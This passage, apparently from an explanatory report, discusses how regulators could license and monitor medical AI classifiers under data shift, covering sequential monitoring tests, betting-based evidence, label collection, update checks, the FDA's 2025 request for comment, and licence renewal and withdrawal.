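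The biggest difficulty is again that a developer has to estimate how the data have changed. Liu and colleagues ran their method on 1,024 simulated cases. It issued certificates in 583 of them with the exact weights for correcting the shift, but in only 8 with estimated weights. The certificates' guarantees held in both versions. A simpler method that treated its estimates as exact produced guarantees that failed too often in 662 cases. When Liu and colleagues tested their method on real data, moving a question-answering system from encyclopaedia articles to news, it issued no certificate.

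The method also assumes that the relation between inputs and labels hasn't changed. This cautious approach suits a regulator that puts the burden of proof on the provider, but in practice most providers would have to collect new labels after a shift.

### Monitoring a model in use

A regulator can also have someone label a sample of cases as they arrive and keep checking the model's accuracy. An ordinary hypothesis test is unsuitable because it controls false alarms only when the data are checked once. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, repeatedly applied a standard method with a 10% error rate as simulated data arrived. The share of runs with at least one false alarm soon rose above 10%.

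Their own procedure works as follows:

1. Before deployment, calculate an upper confidence limit for the model's error rate from labelled test data.
2. Choose how large an increase in the error rate is acceptable, such as 5 percentage points.
3. After each new labelled case, calculate a lower confidence limit for the current error rate, using a method that stays valid however often one looks.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit from step 1 by more than the acceptable increase.

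If the error rate never rises by more than the acceptable amount, the chance that the procedure ever raises an alarm is at most a chosen δ, such as 5%. This holds even if someone checks after every case for years. In step 1, a regulator could use the licence's threshold instead of the original error rate.

The procedure does not raise an alarm for changes that do no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested it on a digit classifier by blurring the digits, drawing zigzags over them or moving them sideways. Only the sideways movement consistently raised the error rate enough for an alarm, although to a person it looks like the most harmless of the three. A monitor that compared only the images might have raised alarms for all three changes.

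Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, monitor a model by betting, as in the 2026 licensing proposal, but the bets are *against* the model. For a required accuracy of τ, one could multiply the evidence after each labelled case by

1 + λ(τ − h),

where h is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. While the model complies, the expected multiplier is at most 1, so the chance that the evidence ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 5%. With τ at 85% and the best stake, it typically takes about 330 labelled cases to reach that level if accuracy has fallen to 80%, and about 42 if it has fallen to 70%. A real monitor would need somewhat more, because it doesn't know the new accuracy and so can't choose the best stake in advance.

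Timans and colleagues use the null hypothesis that the error rate has stayed within its limit at every step. A licence test starts from the reverse, so monitoring moves the burden of proof from the provider to the regulator, and a lack of alarms doesn't show that the model still complies. A hospital that labels no cases would never raise an alarm, and one that labels ten a month would typically take almost three years to detect a fall to 80%.

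### How past success delays an alarm

The figures of 330 and 42 cases are for monitoring that begins when accuracy falls. If monitoring began earlier and the good results from before the fall still count, the alarm can take much longer.

In the betting licence with λ = 0.5 and τ = 0.85, the logarithm of the provider's earnings grows by 0.0223 per case on average while the model is 92% accurate. After 1,000 cases it has grown by about 22.3, so without a cap the earnings would be several billion times the fee C. If accuracy then falls to 80%, the logarithm falls by 0.0528 per case on average, and the uncapped earnings take about 420 more cases (22.3/0.0528) to return to C. Until then, the earnings still look like evidence that the model meets the requirement, although it no longer does.

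An average error rate can also be slow to reveal that a model has become less accurate. When the data may keep changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas test the average error rate since monitoring began. If the error rate is 8% for the first 1,000 cases and then rises to 20%, the average takes another 1,400 cases to reach 15%. A test that allows for sampling error would need still more cases to detect that the average had passed 15%.

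A simple remedy is for the licence to discard any earnings above a cap as they arise. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the same fall in accuracy would typically bring the earnings back to 15 after about 53 cases. Discarding earnings never helps a non-compliant provider, so the licence remains obedient. But a compliant provider can no longer build up a reserve against bad luck, so if the licence lasts long enough, an unlucky run of errors will bring the earnings of any imperfect model below the fee.

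For monitoring, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a method that starts a new test at every case and raises an alarm as soon as any of the tests does. A test that starts just after accuracy falls is not diluted by earlier, better results. However, the method gives a weaker guarantee against false alarms. The chance of ever having one is no longer limited to δ, and the average time to a false alarm is only guaranteed to be at least 1/δ cases. With δ at 5%, that is 20 cases. To guarantee an average of at least 10,000 cases, the regulator would have to set δ at 0.01%. Detecting a fall to 80% would then typically take about 1,000 cases instead of 330.

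Another option is to use only recent cases, for example by starting a new test every 500 cases. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 tests would be 64%. Keeping that overall chance to 5% means allowing each test only a 0.25% chance. Detecting a fall to 80% would then typically take about 660 cases, more than the 500 in each test, while a fall to 70% would take only about 83. Tests on so few cases can therefore catch sudden failures but can miss slow declines.

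### Where the labels come from

All of these monitors need true labels from the period of use, and the number of patients seen before an alarm can be much larger than the number of labels needed. Suppose the requirement concerns arthritis patients at hospital B, where 10% of patients have arthritis. Finding 330 of them means establishing the diagnosis of about 3,300 patients. If the hospital checks only 5% of its patients, it will have seen about 66,000 before the monitor raises an alarm about a fall to 80%.

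Labels from ordinary care are cheaper but can be misleading. If doctors order further tests only when the classifier predicts disease, those tests will reveal its false positives but not the cases it misses. Someone therefore has to check a random sample of the patients classified as healthy. The provider shouldn't choose the sample, because it earns money for as long as the licence lasts. Labels can also arrive late, in which case Podkopaev and Ramdas's procedure still controls false alarms, but any alarm is late too.

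Several researchers have tried to do without labels. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to estimate the first one's errors and monitor its estimates. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* extends sequential monitoring to models that keep adjusting to unlabelled data while in use. These methods can detect harm that comes with a visible change in the inputs. But a fixed error estimator returns the same estimate for the same image, so it can't detect a change in the definition of arthritis. If both models learned from the same data, the estimator may also have learned the same spurious cue.

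A regulator could use such estimates to decide when to pay for labels, but shouldn't accept them as proof that the model still complies.

### Updates to the model

Retraining after the data shift produces a new model that the original evidence doesn't fully cover. Checking an update can take fewer labels than testing from scratch. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, starts from the fact that two versions can differ in accuracy only on inputs where their answers differ. Running both versions identifies those inputs without labels. If the versions disagree on 1% of X-rays, the new one can be at most 1 percentage point less accurate than the old one.

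In Balachandran's experiments, 56% of harmless updates needed no labels. When labels were needed, the method used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling randomly chosen cases.

Such an overall comparison is not enough for spurious features. In the example with two hospitals, arthritis patients at hospital B make up 5% of all patients. If the two models disagree on 1% of all patients, those patients could all be in this group, and accuracy in the group could then fall by 20 points. Balachandran's method can test parts of the data separately, and a regulator should require a separate test for each group that the licence protects. The regulator should also compare every update with the version it originally approved. If each of five updates may lose 2 points relative to the previous one, the last could be 10 points worse than the model that passed the test.

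Comparing the two versions shows only whether the new one is worse on current data. The updated model could give the same answers on all of that data and still respond differently to a new tag, so any marker swap in the change control plan is still necessary.

### The FDA's request for comment

On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in use, as Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that companies evaluate many of these devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, and says such methods are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It adds that performance may worsen when patients, clinical practice, data inputs or hospital infrastructure change.

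The FDA asked for methods that hospitals already use on a large scale. Its questions covered:

- the measures that companies and hospitals use, and over what period
- the balance between automated monitoring and review by experts
- the sources of data, and how to deal with gaps in them
- what should trigger a closer evaluation, and how to respond when performance gets worse
- the obstacles to monitoring, and what encourages people to do it

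None of the questions specifically concerned spurious features or accuracy in small groups. The FDA accepted comments until 1 December 2025 and stressed that the request was neither draft nor final guidance.

The questions about triggers and responses matter most for a licence, and statistics alone can't answer them. A statistician can calculate how long it takes to detect a fall from 92% to 80%, but somebody has to decide whether that delay is acceptable and who pays for the labels.

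The FDA had already suggested in draft guidance that companies prepare monitoring plans. As Yoo and Bailey (2025) describe in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, a plan would set out how the company collects data, looks for the causes of a decline in performance and deploys corrections. They expect the agency may one day require such plans in applications. In the EU, Article 72 of the AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them in proportion to the risk. A company could satisfy such a general duty by tracking only overall accuracy.

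### Limiting, renewing and withdrawing a licence

A licence is easier to enforce if it names the conditions that the evidence covers. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that regulators should require explicit limits on tasks, populations and model versions, with evidence for each. For interactive software, they add limits on languages, interfaces and tools. A licence for the arthritis classifier might cover one version of the model, used on adult knee X-rays from two named scanner types at hospitals A and B.

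They also want the approval documents to list the changes that require a new evaluation, such as a new patient population or workflow, and to name who can suspend use. This is useful because many harmful changes are easy to notice without statistics. A hospital knows when it has bought a scanner, changed its tags or adopted a new definition of a disease. If the licence requires the hospital to report such events, the regulator can ask for the model to be tested on images from the new scanner before anyone relies on its answers for those images. Waiting for a monitor to detect the effect could expose thousands of patients to errors.

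Mukundan and colleagues warn that a limit recorded only in technical documents may have little effect on what people do. The software could block images from a scanner that the licence doesn't cover, but it can't easily stop doctors from changing how they use its answers, so staff procedures have to govern that use.

The proposed response depends on the finding. If the evidence supports only a narrow use, the regulator should permit only that use. If evidence is missing, the regulator should ask for more, narrow the use or withhold permission. If new evidence contradicts an important assumption, the regulator should suspend the affected uses and reconsider past decisions. For the arthritis classifier, that could mean having a doctor recheck the X-rays of patients the classifier has cleared since the scanner changed.

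Their proposal has no numerical thresholds, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether it leads to better decisions. Narrow limits also create more work, because a provider that wants to sell to 100 hospitals may have to gather evidence for many combinations of patients and equipment. A regulator could reduce this work by letting hospitals share evidence when they use the same scanners and treat similar patients, though they might still differ in a cue that nobody has considered.

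Monitoring leaves the burden of proof with the regulator, but an expiry date returns it to the provider. To renew the licence, the provider would have to pass the original kind of test again on recent cases. Suppose it repeats the test every year with 200 patients and a pass mark of 170. A model that detects arthritis in 90% of patients has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in ten years. A model at 85%, which also meets the 80% requirement, would have only about a 5% chance of passing five renewals in a row. A larger sample at each renewal would reduce these failures. If accuracy falls between renewals and no monitor detects it, the model stays in use until the next renewal, six months later on average.

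Withdrawing a licence too readily can also harm patients by taking away a model that helps them. If 50 hospitals each run a monitor with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. To keep the overall chance at 5%, each monitor would have to raise an alarm only when its evidence reached 1,000 times the starting value, rather than 20 times. A single hospital would then typically need about 760 labelled cases to detect a fall to 80%.

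The regulator could use both levels. If the evidence reached 20, the provider would have to run a new test at that hospital, and if it reached 1,000, the regulator would suspend the licence there until the model passed. If several hospitals with the same scanner reached the lower level within a short time, the regulator could suspend the model's licence for that scanner everywhere.
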